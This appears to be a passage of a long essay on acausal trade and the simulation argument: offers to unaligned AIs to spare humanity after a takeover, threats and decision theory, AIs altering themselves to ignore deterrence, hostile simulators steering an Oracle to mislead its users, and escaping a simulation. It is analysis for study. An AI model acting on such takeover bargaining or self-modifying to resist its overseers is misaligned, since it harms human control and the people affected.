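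His example has three planets of equal weight. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI, and each would give up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that the winners will give resources to the losers' AIs in return for sparing the losing planets, but only those planets that would have done the same if they had won. The agreement cuts each planet's chance of being wiped out from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent, because they die only if all three lose. Even a single winner could offer each of the two AIs one two-thousandth of a universe, which is 2.5 million times what a year's delay would lose at Ord's rate.

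Soares replies that the better planets would leave the pool as soon as they thought harder about their chances. He compares the others to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour, and who can ask for charity but can't expect anyone to share a cancer policy with him. Greenblatt answers that the smoker would have been a good customer at the age of ten, and that a UDT agent sticks to the policy it would have chosen then, even if it could now easily look up the answer. Every planet in his example would prefer to make the deal before finding out how competent it is.

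Soares thinks a civilisation can easily make a choice that doesn't depend on a distant digit of pi, but ignoring its own competence is different, because that competence affects all of its reasoning. He compares the policy to a contract that is void if the customer reads the fine print, which sensible customers would distrust. A competent civilisation would also have better uses for its insurance budget. For example, if it feared that a group of rogues might launch an AI too early, it could work out what that AI would want and offer to pay it directly.

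Greenblatt then limits the pool to civilisations that look no more competent than ours. He takes Soares to put the probability of a takeover at about 85 per cent, and asks him to imagine all the civilisations that look about as likely to fail. Greenblatt expects that more than one in a thousand of them would survive even if the facts about alignment turned out to be very bad. If each survivor gives up a millionth of its resources, the total is a billionth of a universe per failure, which is five times what is needed to cover a year's delay without aliens.

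In his summary of this argument, Soares also supposed that the AI charges a thousand times the basic price to allow for distance, transaction costs and competing offers. That leaves a trillionth of a universe for the humans, which would not cover even a month's delay, but Redwood Research estimates that a trillionth is enough to preserve people as software. The AI's markup could therefore determine whether the pool saves living people or only recordings of them, and nobody has any evidence of what that markup would be.

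Soares's main objection is that the failures may be correlated. If alignment is too hard for us, it may be too hard for every civilisation that resembles us, and a pool of such civilisations would have no survivors to help the rest. This also weakens the three-planet example, since planets that always succeed or fail together gain nothing from insuring one another.

Civilisations could reduce the correlation by deliberately trying different things. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches to alignment works, and that the first has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one. If all three planets use the first, there is a 40 per cent chance that they all die. If each tosses a coin to choose, the chance that all three pick the wrong approach is 1/8, and in every other case somebody survives to pay. But each planet's own chance of keeping control falls from 60 to 50 per cent, so someone who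 wants good people to control as many planets as possible should refuse. (Branches of a single history would need a quantum coin, because otherwise they might all choose alike.) A LessWrong post from May 2025 raises the question in its title, *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*

### Other buyers

Other AIs may outbid the human survivors. Soares imagines an AI that wants paperclips and another, in a different doomed branch, that wants staples. The second AI offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the first turns one planet into staples. If their branches are equally common, the offer is worth two planets to the first AI. Ten planets from human survivors who are a tenth as common are worth only one, so the first AI would prefer the other AI's offer.

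Matolcsi thinks that few rivals would outbid humans for the Earth. An AI that values all planets equally has no reason to pay more than one planet's worth for it, whereas many humans would pay ten planets' worth or far more to save the people who live there. The staple-maker can trade for any other planet, so it competes with humans only by raising the general price of planets. This is a serious problem for survivors who can barely afford one planet, but not for those who could pay a thousand times the price.

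Other buyers might want humans themselves. Soares thinks an AI could kill everyone, keep recordings of their brains, and sell these to aliens it meets while expanding. Greenblatt points out that recordings can be copied, so selling them to one buyer need not deprive another. But some buyers could have purposes we would hate, and even well-meaning aliens might give people freedom and grant them wishes, which many would not survive. Soares expects sales to nearby aliens to affect what happens to us more than any insurance pool would, and thinks the results are more likely to be strange than nice.

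Matolcsi also thinks such sales make the deception unnecessary. Suppose creators find an alien species whose AI has taken over. They could hide, wait for the AI to give its makers one star, and then reward it with two. Or they could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers another star to live on. Either way, the creators spend two stars, the AI gains one and its makers get one. He still wants to run some simulations, so that an AI that finds no friendly aliens within reach will also expect a reward.

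### A payment, with or without a trick

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* notes that its scheme relies on people in more successful worlds paying to save people in less fortunate ones, not on a clever trick as the title suggests. Soares, arguing from the opposite side, agrees. He thinks the simulations contribute nothing and only an offer by surviving branches to pay the AI could work. After reading the comments, Matolcsi said he would now put more emphasis on insurance between young civilisations that don't yet know how good they are at alignment or how large their universe is.

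They still disagree about whether simulations are useful in practice. Matolcsi accepts that an AI which follows UDT and values every planet equally needs only a reliable prediction that survivors will keep their side of the trade. But he thinks the first AI to take over may not reason this well, and might respond to a high probability of being simulated even if it would ignore an abstract argument about trade. He also suspects that survivors can't predict an AI's behaviour accurately without running something much like a simulation.

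One commenter described the trade as a multiplier on success. It lets people in worlds that solve alignment use part of their gains to help people in other worlds, but it doesn't give humanity as a whole any more planets. Since only worlds that solve alignment can provide what the trade requires, it gives nobody a reason to work less hard on solving alignment.

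## When is such an offer a threat, and can rival simulations cancel it?

Creators who lack the resources to reward an AI might instead try to frighten it into cooperating, by promising to switch off any simulated AI that refuses or to make it suffer. This counts as a threat if the simulated AI ends up worse off than if its creators had never run it.

### Worse off than what?

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the world outside loses nothing when its creators switch it off, because there will be as many paperclips as if they had never run it. Its only reason to comply is the reward of ten planets, so the proposal is an offer and not a threat.

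An AI that cares only about surviving is a harder case. Under the terms described earlier, a simulated AI is certain to survive if it hands over power, has a 50 per cent chance if it only spares the humans, and has at most a 25 per cent chance if it does neither. Suppose the creators run 50 such AIs and all of them refuse. About twelve survive, and none would have existed without the simulations, so an AI that cares about how many of its copies survive is better off than if the creators had run none.

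But the AI may care instead about its own chance of surviving, whichever copy it is. With no simulations, an AI that had seized power would be sure to survive. In the earlier example with 50 simulations, its chance falls to 75 per cent if it refuses and to 93 per cent if it hands over power. By this measure, the creators have harmed it just by running the simulations, so their terms look like a threat.

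Torture is easier to classify, because a life of torture is presumably worse than no life. The demand that Dr. Evil's duplicate surrender or be tortured was a threat by either standard.

### Why refuse a threat?

Soares argued in 2022 that an AI following functional decision theory (FDT) would not give in to threats. He imagined someone who plans to build an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. If humans survive, they will run many copies of it and hold the signal at zero for any copy that refuses to give them half the universe. An FDT agent compares the policies of yielding and refusing. If it yields, people will threaten it, and many copies will exist with an average reward of perhaps half the maximum. If it never yields, nobody gains by threatening it, so probably only one copy will exist, with the full reward.

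The humans might carry out the threat anyway, in which case refusing would lead to a lower total reward. Soares answers that they would have to examine the AI, see that it does not yield, and then spend resources punishing it with nothing to gain. People who defend a threat because it might work concede that they wouldn't carry it out if they knew it was useless. If they would punish the AI whatever it did, it would also have no reason to yield.

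Soares is less certain about creators who punish refusal by nature rather than to get results, but suspects that the AI would still refuse, because other agents would pretend to have the same nature. Suppose an AI might meet a hundred agents, each able to demand two planets and to destroy ten if the AI refuses. Ninety-five of them predict the AI's response and threaten it only if the threat will work. The other five always threaten and always punish refusal.

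- If the AI always yields, it loses 100 × 2 = 200 planets.
- If it always refuses, it loses 5 × 10 = 50 planets.
- If it yields only to the stubborn five, it loses 5 × 2 = 10 planets.

Yielding only to the stubborn agents gives the other 95 a reason to make themselves stubborn and hide that they did so on purpose, which makes this policy worse than it looks. If they succeed, the AI loses 200 planets again. If more than 20 of the hundred had been stubborn from the start, always yielding would have been better than always refusing. So FDT has no general rule against yielding. Soares's conclusion depends on which agents the AI expects to meet, and he calls it a pretty strong guess.

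Causal decision theory (CDT) gives less protection. A CDT agent that thinks it is probably simulated will comply if complying causes its creators to leave it running, and it won't consider whether its compliance encourages more threats. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over may well follow something like CDT, which he considers common among humans. A commenter disagreed, pointing to how people naturally respond to threats.

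### Offers that leave every AI better off

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to benefit from having been created, whatever it does, so even one that refuses his offer can expect a computer to run on. His reasons are partly moral, but he also wants to make sure that his terms don't count as threats under decision theory.

The same commenter warned that anyone who fools young superintelligences should expect retaliation from adult ones. Matolcsi replied that he doesn't want to fool them into acting against their interests, only to offer them deals that benefit them.

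His design works well for an AI that wants paperclips, but not for one that only wants to survive. If the creators guaranteed its survival even after a refusal, they would remove any appearance of a threat, but also its reason to comply, since it wants nothing else from them. They can influence it only by making its survival depend on what it does. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether to count survivors or look at each AI's chances, which remains unresolved.

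An AI that is always miserable raises a different problem, because giving it a computer to run on wouldn't make it glad to exist. Matolcsi refuses to create such AIs mainly on moral grounds, but he also finds it plausible that one would regard the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in. A simulated AI might try to create a miserable being itself, to see whether anyone intervened. Matolcsi says the creators would stop the AI and might then withhold the computer, though they wouldn't punish it. Losing the computer would leave an AI that wants paperclips no worse off than if it had never been run.

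### Could an AI make itself deaf to threats?

In 2010, a commenter on LessWrong suggested a defence against Rolf Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI by promising to simulate it. Before it first looks at the outside world, the AI could alter itself so that it can't understand such threats. Anyone who later simulates the AI will see it make this change before learning of any promise, and will know that threatening it is useless. This lets the AI move first, even if the promise was made before the AI existed.

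Another commenter replied that this defeats deterrence only if every AI ignores threats from all agents, including those it considers irrational, and every simulation meant to deter an AI counts as a threat. The commenter saw no reason to believe either.

The second condition fails for an offer of planets, and an AI that can't think about creators will miss good offers. In the running example, a policy of complying gains 5 planets on average and loses 0.99, so an AI that made itself unable to consider any creator's offer would give up about four planets. It would do better to ignore only threats, but it would have to understand both threats and offers to tell them apart.

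An FDT agent doesn't need to alter itself, since it already follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to. The alteration would be more useful to a CDT agent, which might otherwise yield once it heard the threat. But the AI would have to make the change before it hears of the threat, and if it learns from human writing, it will probably have read about such threats long before it can edit its own code.

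### Can a victorious AI run simulations of its own?

Lucius Bushnaq argued in a comment on Matolcsi's proposal that an AI can run simulations too. After it has taken over the universe, it can simulate many young AIs that are about to take over, and let them all do as they like. A young AI that expects this will think it is more likely to be in one of these simulations than in one that humans run. The simulations can be short and crude, as long as they fool a young AI.

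Suppose the probability of a world where humans win and run N simulations is p. In the remaining worlds, an unsimulated AI wins and runs M simulations of its younger self. All the young AIs have the same evidence, and under self-indication the probability of being in a human simulation is

pN / (pN + (1 − p)(M + 1))

To reduce this probability to d, the AI needs

M = pN(1 − d) / ((1 − p)d) − 1

When p and d are small, this is roughly pN/d, which is Bushnaq's estimate. With 50 human simulations, the numbers are:

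| Chance that humans win | Remaining doubt | Simulations the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 504 |
| 50% | 1% | 4,949 |

The less likely humans were to win, the fewer simulations the AI needs. Bushnaq concluded that humans would have to spend about c/p in resources to save themselves, where c is what the AI loses by sparing them.

But the shared rule for complying, pNR > (1 − p)c, already implies this figure without any rival simulations. The total reward NR must exceed (1 − p)c/p, which is 99 planets when p is 1 per cent and c is one planet. Bushnaq himself doubted there would be an arms race, since the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI with a good decision theory. He compared it to Alice and Bob negotiating over a chocolate pie. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight for the pie, Bob can expect only a small slice, and simulating Alice won't get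 him a larger one.

The inequality shows why. In the AI's own simulations, complying brings neither a reward nor a punishment, so it makes no difference to the total. Agents that combine self-locating beliefs and decision theory differently may still respond to these simulations, as the running example shows:

| | Complies if | Effect of the AI's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| UDT, CDT with self-indication, or EDT with self-sampling | pNR > (1 − p)c | None |
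| CDT with self-sampling | pR > (1 − p)c/(M + 1) | Starts to comply at 9 simulations |
| EDT with self-indication | pN²R > (1 − p)(M + 1)c | Stops complying at 252 simulations |

The defence backfires if the young AI uses CDT and self-sampling. The rival simulations make it less confident that it is unsimulated, and only the unsimulated AI loses a planet by complying. The probability that humans are simulating it stays the same, because self-sampling doesn't favour worlds with more agents.

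Neutral simulations don't by themselves change how an AI that only wants to survive ranks its options, either. Suppose there are 49, and the AI survives in all of them whatever it does. Its overall chance of survival is then 99.8 per cent if it hands over power, 99.5 per cent if it only spares the humans, and 99.25 per cent if it does neither. The order is unchanged, though an AI that ignores small differences might no longer care which option it takes.

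However, an unsimulated AI that hands over power won't be able to run these simulations later. If it follows EDT, it will treat handing over power as evidence that the simulations don't exist. It will then compare 99.5 per cent for keeping power and sparing the humans with 93 per cent for handing it over, and so keep power. A CDT agent takes the number of simulations as given, so it hands power over. Matolcsi recognised that an AI might conquer the universe and then give eternal life to copies of its younger self, and said he didn't know how to reason about this. He still expected it to spare the humans, because this would take few resources and improve its chances in a simulation run by humans.

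### When simulations reward refusal

A victorious AI could also use its simulations to reward young AIs for taking the planet. If it gives T planets to each of M young AIs that do so, and these count as a gain, a UDT agent complies only if

pNR > (1 − p)(c + MT)

If p is 1 per cent, the creators' 500 planets make the left-hand side 5. The AI can outbid them with just over four planets in total, because it is 99 times as likely to win as humans are.

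But the victorious AI and the young one have the same goals. If both want paperclips, the victorious AI would have turned those four planets into paperclips anyway, so giving them to a copy produces no extra paperclips. Only an AI that cares which copy owns the planets has a reason to accept the bribe. This resembles the mistake Soares found in plans to reward an AI with resources from its own universe.

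A bidder with different goals could offer something of real value, but it would need a reason to give up more than four planets to stop an AI from sparing one. Matolcsi replied to Bushnaq that a rival would have to give up more to outbid humanity than to run the simulations, and that few rivals would want the Earth as much as humans do. His reply doesn't cover a rival that particularly wants humanity gone.

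### Hostile creators and the malign prior

Creators could also use simulations to make an AI harm the people who rely on it. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, described a way to do this in a 2016 blog post. In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) lists some of the later discussion but says the argument never made sense.

The Solomonoff prior is an idealised rule for predicting data. It gives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to every n-bit computer program that could have produced the data so far. To predict what comes next, it adds up the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation. Short programs have the most influence, however long they take to run.

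Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out how agents in another universe could exploit this rule:

1. Some short programs compute entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent agents evolve in some of them. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe and a place in it from which to read data.
2. The agents realise that people elsewhere may use the Solomonoff prior for important decisions. They simulate those people's world and write accurate predictions in the place where a short program would read them.
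3. When an important decision arrives, they write whatever prediction will lead to the choice they want.

A program that computes our universe seems a better explanation of our data, but it must also specify where in that universe the data are. The agents can save some of this information by concentrating on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that they could focus on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and on one in a thousand decisions. Together, these give them an advantage of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits.

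Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and later starts to lie need not be longer than one that is always honest. The program only computes a universe, and the agents in it decide to lie, so nobody has to write the lie into the program.

Another objection is that agents with opposite aims would cancel one another out and, foreseeing this, wouldn't try. Xu answers that one simple universe may have most of the influence, since a universe's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description. If a hundred universes have equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect a hundredth of the gains. They might also trade acausally and push for a shared aim.

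A review of Xu's essay argues that the danger extends beyond the Solomonoff prior to any AI that prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as directly about its own observations, and can work out what sort of agents simple universes tend to contain.

### The Oracle and the President

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, leaves out the program lengths. He imagines an Oracle, an AI that only makes honest predictions. Humans must choose between going to war with some aliens and giving in to their demands, and they ask the Oracle whether their President would be glad of each choice ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice.

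The Oracle reasons that someone could cheaply run millions of simulations of just its own experiences at this moment, to influence unsimulated Oracles. It works out that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. In their simulations, they would show it a satisfied President if it had advised giving in and a dissatisfied one if it had advised war. Suppose the ordinary chance of satisfaction is 90 per cent after war and 20 per cent after giving in, and the Oracle is 99 per cent confident that it is in such a simulation. Its predictions will be

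war: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.9 per cent

giving in: 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 99.2 per cent

A farmer on the border can object that nobody would simulate his whole life just to fool an Oracle. This gives him good evidence that he isn't simulated, but the Oracle may still conclude that he doesn't exist.

Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for probabilities rather than expected values. If the real decision settles the fate of many planets and the simulated one settles almost nothing, the 1 per cent chance that the Oracle is unsimulated should determine its advice. Running a million tiny simulations can change a probability, but it adds little to what depends on the choice, which is also why neutral simulations leave the inequality unchanged. If the simulators offer something valuable outside the simulation, Matolcsi considers that a fair deal, which should influence the decision.

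One commenter pointed out that calculating expected values also requires a prior over possible worlds, so the same problem may arise in choosing that prior. Another suggested that humans who had won might run simulations to recapture the Oracle, and saw no reason to think this less likely than simulations run by aliens. Matolcsi replied that uncertainty about the simulators' goals isn't enough protection, because all of them would benefit if humans gave power to an AI whose job was to find out what possible simulators want and provide it. He considers much of the Oracle's reasoning speculative, doubts that ordinary training would produce such an Oracle, and expects the argument to matter little in the near future.

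Wyeth (2025) was once a sceptic but takes the danger more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, though he still has many reservations. An AI that used the Solomonoff prior would not expect to be running on a computer inside the universe it was predicting, and Wyeth thinks this mistake might make it open to attack. A commenter on the essay remained unconvinced, noting that any real AI could only approximate the prior and that the argument might not apply to the approximation.

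One defence would be to refuse to deal with hostile simulators, much as an agent using functional decision theory refuses threats. If an unsimulated AI always acts as though it is outside any simulation, nobody can influence it by simulating it. A second defence would be to give simulated worlds a prior probability of zero, but people who train an AI on examples may be unable to set its prior directly. Both defences would also make an AI ignore creators who offered it a good deal.

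### Armstrong's barrier to acausal trade

Stuart Armstrong, who developed anthropic decision theory, has proposed a way to build an agent that doesn't take part in acausal trade. A random event determines whether anyone switches the agent on, and the agent counts only the value that switching it on adds to what would have happened anyway.

Suppose the agent can produce 100 units of value on its own. A distant civilisation will produce ten more if it predicts that the agent would give up one unit for the civilisation's benefit. The civilisation can't observe whether the agent has been switched on, so it produces the ten units either way. If the agent takes the deal, its world contains 99 + 10 = 109 units when it is on and 10 when it is off, a difference of 99. If it refuses, the difference is 100, so it refuses.

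Acausal trade has natural obstacles too. A distant party knows nothing about a particular agent beyond what it can infer about agents in general, so an unusual agent can't expect others to offer it anything. The parties may also have incompatible goals or ideas of fairness. If fewer of them take part, each gains less and so contributes less, which Armstrong calls a double decrease. But there may be so many potential traders that a great deal of trade remains.

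Being simulated removes much of this protection. Creators can see exactly what kind of agent they have, however unusual, and they can also see whether X happens, because it happens inside their simulation. If they produce ten units only when the agent is on and complies, the agent makes a difference of 109 by complying and 100 by refusing. An agent that isn't sure whether it is simulated may therefore comply even when it isn't simulated, which is in effect acausal trade.

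Armstrong suggests writing some physics into the agent's goal, so that it values human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. A simulation that met this description would be indistinguishable from the real world, and its people would matter just as much. But an agent with this goal would ignore all evidence of creators. Even if the voice of a god came from every electron in the universe, the agent would treat it as an unlikely quantum fluke.

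Armstrong would multiply the value of each world by a factor, r, that reflects how realistic the world is, so that the agent stays competent if it turns out to be in a simulation. The factor would be close to one for ordinary worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. If the agent can't change r by its own actions, this is equivalent to giving simulated worlds a lower prior probability.

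Applied to the shared rule, the factor gives

r × pNR > (1 − p)c

In the running example, the agent stops complying when r is below about 0.2. Creators could make up for a low r by offering more planets, unless the value the agent can gain has an upper limit. Armstrong recommends such a limit, which also protects the agent from people who promise it absurdly large rewards.

He accepts that every solution has a drawback, because an agent that acts as though it isn't simulated will lose something if it is. The makers of an AI could lose something too. If they ever lost control of it, the same barrier that protects them against hostile creators would weaken the AI's reason to spare them in the hope of a reward.

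## What should people do who suspect they are simulated but do not know by whom?

An agent that wants to please its creators has to guess what they would like, and Soares doubts that it can guess correctly. He accepts that some copies of him probably exist in simulations, but sees no particular reason to expect the people running them to reward an AI for being kind to humans. They could just as well reward it for being very good at pursuing its own goals, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. He thinks it is wishful thinking to imagine creators who want kindness.

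Both of his alternatives are weaker than they look if the creators want indirect trade. An unsimulated AI will pursue its own goals anyway, so creators gain nothing by rewarding that. Creators who love corkscrews have something to gain, but an AI with a whole universe can make some corkscrews and still leave one planet alone. Two possible wishes conflict only if the agent lacks the resources to satisfy both. Creators with other purposes are harder to predict. If they were testing characters for a video game, they might keep whichever AI conquered the world fastest.

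People who wonder about their own creators have even less information, since nobody has published an offer addressed to them. The forum discussion *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* contains proposals, many of them contradictory. Our creators might be our descendants, or live under different physics. They might want to trade with us, or be about to lose interest. One commenter thought the world's suffering shows that they don't care about morality. But creators who want to know how unsimulated people behave can't remove suffering without spoiling their results, and creators like Matolcsi might allow it and make up for it in an afterlife. Suffering is stronger evidence against creators who would step in whenever someone was in pain.

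### When do opposite possibilities cancel?

A similar problem arises for Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the reward for belief, if God exists, is infinite. Denis Diderot objected that there might be more than one god, and William James objected that God might not reward people who believe because of a calculation. These objections are hard to answer if the reward is infinite, because a 1 per cent chance of an infinite reward is worth as much as a 99 per cent chance. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that they are easier to answer when rewards are finite. One then has to consider how probable and how valuable each reward is, as in any other decision.

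Suppose some creators give ten planets to an agent that spares the inhabited planet, and others give ten to an agent that takes it. Let a be the share of creators who reward sparing it and b the share who reward taking it. In the running example with 50 simulations, sparing the planet gained the agent 5 planets on average and lost it 0.99. The gain is now 5(a − b), so the agent should spare the planet if a − b is above about 0.2.

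| Creators who reward sparing | Creators who reward taking | Creators who don't react | Average gain from sparing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.5 | Spare it |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | Take it |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | Take it |

In the second row, the opposite wishes cancel out. Nothing cancels in the third row, but too few creators make the offer. *Our Reality* suggests that a paperclip maximiser is simulating species like ours to learn what kinds of AI they build. It would want its subjects to believe what unsimulated beings believe, so that they behave the same way. Rewarding kindness or cruelty could distort its sample, so it might belong in the column for creators who don't react. If creators like this run most simulations, an agent has less to gain by being kind, but it still has no reason to be cruel.

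If an agent has no more reason to think her creators want one thing than its opposite, the two possibilities cancel out. For example, she has no more reason to think they reward people for putting on the left shoe first than for starting with the right. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argues that kindness to humanity is different, because a young AI can ask who would want to simulate this particular moment on Earth. The obvious candidates are whoever won control of the Earth's future, which could be people or an AI that defeated them. Matolcsi thinks people would have at least as much reason to simulate the period as an AI would, so he concludes that the probability that the creators are friendly is at least as high as humanity's chance of winning.

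That chance may be low, in which case most creators would be victorious AIs. But a victorious AI has little to gain by rewarding its younger self for harming people, so it would usually be a creator who doesn't react. Its simulations would reduce *a* without increasing *b*. Nobody has given a comparable argument for any particular way an ordinary person should behave.

### Living for an audience

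Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, thinks people can draw some practical conclusions without knowing who their creators are. He says people should base decisions on a probability-weighted average over the worlds they might be in, so even a small chance of being simulated should have some effect. He assumes people want the usual things, such as a long life, the welfare of others and a good reputation. To guess what simulations our descendants will run, he looks at why people make simulations now. He expects some to be for research, but perhaps the vast majority for storytelling and entertainment.

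In one of his examples, someone in the future simulates a party at the turn of the millennium in order to attend it. The simulation lasts one night and contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the visitor goes for a walk in the city, the computer may erase the people at the party and create a crowd in the street instead. A simulated guest who knew this and wanted to live would make sure that everyone enjoyed themselves and nobody left. She would have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because she will never retire and the simulation doesn't include Ethiopia.

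Real people know nothing so specific about their situation, but Hanson thinks that many of the possibilities favour the same behaviour:

- Live more for today, because few simulations are likely to last through all of human history.
- Care less about people far away, since some may be very simple programs, like film extras who mumble to look as if they are talking.
- Take part in important events and be entertaining, so that the creators keep you in the simulation.
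- Keep famous people happy and interested in you, because the creators may be playing them.
- Live a praiseworthy life, in case the creators enjoy judging people. (Hanson jokes that people who like to play God are unlikely to put much emphasis on humility.)
- Make the world look likely to become rich, because the creators' own history led to rich descendants, and they may prefer simulations that resemble it.

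The effects are small unless one is fairly confident of being simulated. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she is simulated, and thinks half of all simulations like hers would end before she retires. She should then value her pension 10 per cent less, which is a reason to save slightly less but not to stop saving. If she also thinks half of the people in distant countries would not be real in a simulation, she should give their interests 10 per cent less weight. A charity abroad that does twice as much good as one at home would still be the better choice.

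Some of Hanson's advice conflicts. If everyone lived for today, the world would not look likely to become rich. He also doesn't want too many people to become confident that they are simulated, in case the creators then stop the simulation, but he adds that too few people saying so might also be a problem, because some people in the creators' own history probably did. He acknowledges that future simulations will differ from present ones in ways he can't foresee. He later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he doubts he is living in a simulation, because people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers. If our descendants have as little interest in us, all of his advice matters less.

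### Could our own experiments end the world?

One danger Greene sees is running ancestor simulations of our own. Our creators' computer would have to run those too, along with any simulations inside them. Programmers usually stop a program that gets stuck in a loop or uses up the computer's memory, and our creators might stop our simulation for the same reason. They could instead change our physics or psychology so that we never built such simulations, but if they were studying history, changes that large might make the results useless.

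He illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who is writing a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program will end any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run it. Running the program is worth 1 to Margaret if she is unsimulated and −1 if simulated, while not running it is worth 0.

Margaret's choice is evidence of what the unsimulated Margaret does, because they have the same reasons. If the unsimulated Margaret runs a million simulations, then a Margaret who decides to run the program is almost certainly in one of them. Running it is then worth about −1, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends against it. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends running it if she is less than 50 per cent confident that she is simulated. But her confidence that she is simulated, and that running the program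 will kill her, should rise as she leans towards running it and fall as she leans against it. Some philosophers conclude that CDT gives her no stable advice. Greene thinks she shouldn't run the program and, having decided not to, should believe that she is unsimulated.

He thinks much the same is true of our civilisation, which would lose far more if its world ended than it could gain from ancestor simulations. He compares these simulations with experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. If the safety review had found even a 0.001 per cent chance that the experiments would destroy the world, physicists would have needed an extremely good reason to continue.

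The other danger is an experiment to find out whether we are simulated, which Greene compares to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Physicists led by Martin Savage have suggested looking at high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simulation. A normal result would prove very little, since a good simulation would also produce one, but an abnormal result could show that we are simulated and might spoil the simulation for creators using it to study history.

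The comparison is weaker if the creators have options other than ending the world. Unsimulated physicists would do such experiments too, so only discovering that we are simulated would make a simulated history less realistic. Creators who wanted to avoid that could fake the measurements, or rewind the simulation and remove the result. Greene admits that our creators might reward us for finding out, or upload us to paradise when the simulation ends. He considers such hopes similar to speculative theology, and argues that our ignorance should make us cautious. But his prediction also depends on what the creators want, and like Hanson, he bases it on how people use simulations now. Hanson wants the world to look as if it will produce rich and powerful descendants, but Greene thinks one thing those descendants could do, running ancestor simulations, is especially dangerous.

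### Is the near future worth more than it seems?

If most simulations are short, long-term plans achieve nothing in most of them. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, calculates how much this should matter to altruists who believe that effects over billions of years outweigh everything else. His example of short-term help is turning lawns into gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer. For long-term work, he uses the example of spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems in detail, because the simulated animals would suffer.

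Like Dai, Tomasik thinks people should regard themselves as all of their copies at once. If someone helps those around her, all her copies do the same, and her good deed happens many times over. If she works on the far future, only her unsimulated copies achieve anything, because the others have no far future to influence. He calculates the ratio of the value of long-term work, L, to that of short-term help, S, as

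L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

The other symbols mean the following:

- E is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, with more weight on richer minds.
- N is the average amount of experience that a civilisation's computers will produce in the far future.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future.
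- F is the share of future experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets about to colonise space.

He sets T at 10⁴, in case one part in ten thousand of future experience is a hundred million times as intense as ours. He sets D at 10⁻³, with a factor of ten because we are less sure whether a long-term action will do good or harm, and a factor of a hundred because later generations or AIs may undo it. He sets F at 10⁻⁶ by assuming that civilisations devote one part in ten thousand to simulating their past, and 1 per cent of that to the period just before space colonisation. Since E/N may be below 10⁻³⁰, he ignores it, and the ratio is

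10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷

Long-term work is therefore still ten million times as valuable as short-term help. If there were no simulations, F would be zero, and with E/N at 10⁻³⁰ the ratio would be 10³¹. On the same numbers, a person has only about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of being unsimulated, but long-term work is more valuable because it would achieve so much if she is.

Short-term help can have more impact than long-term work only if F is greater than T × D. Tomasik's values make T × D equal to 10, and F can't exceed 1, so long-term work would have more impact however many simulations there were. To reverse the result, one must also doubt his other numbers. For example, if D is 10⁻⁷ and T is 1, meaning that future experience is no more intense than ours, the ratio is 0.1. Tomasik says the numbers are very uncertain, and thinks F could be anywhere from nearly 100 per cent to below 10⁻¹⁵.

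Tomasik argues that short-term help has astronomical effects if enough copies of us give it. This answers the objection that we should act as though we were unsimulated because only then can our actions have astronomical effects. His argument doesn't require believing that all copies choose together, since he gets exactly the same ratio for an agent that follows causal decision theory and uses self-sampling to estimate the probability that it is unsimulated.

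He also considers whether simulated people could affect the far future by helping their creators, for instance by making scientific discoveries, but he thinks this is unlikely to matter much. Creators who wanted to learn about the universe would do better to use advanced AI than to simulate a world of primates, few of whom do research. If they only want to see how civilisations develop, we don't need to do anything special to help. One simulation among many would add little, like one response to a survey of 5,000 people, and the creators might have goals we would not want to support.

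Tomasik is more worried that the creators might undo the benefits of short-term help. If we reduce the number of wild animals, our simulation needs less computing power, and the creators might use the spare power to simulate more planets like ours, with more suffering animals. But he thinks they would probably use some of it for other purposes. They may need only a limited number of simulations, and some of the computing power in each one goes to things like weather, so 10 per cent fewer animals wouldn't mean 10 per cent more simulations.

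### Leaving for a richer world

Wei Dai makes a more hopeful assumption about what simulated people can achieve outside. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), he suggests that there may be universes with far more computing power than ours, some of which contain simulations of us. If we could move into one of these universes or influence what happens there, we might do far more good than we could with all the resources of our own. He lists four ways in which we might get out of a simulation:

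- We find and exploit a flaw in the computer that runs it.
- We find and exploit a flaw in the creators' psychology.
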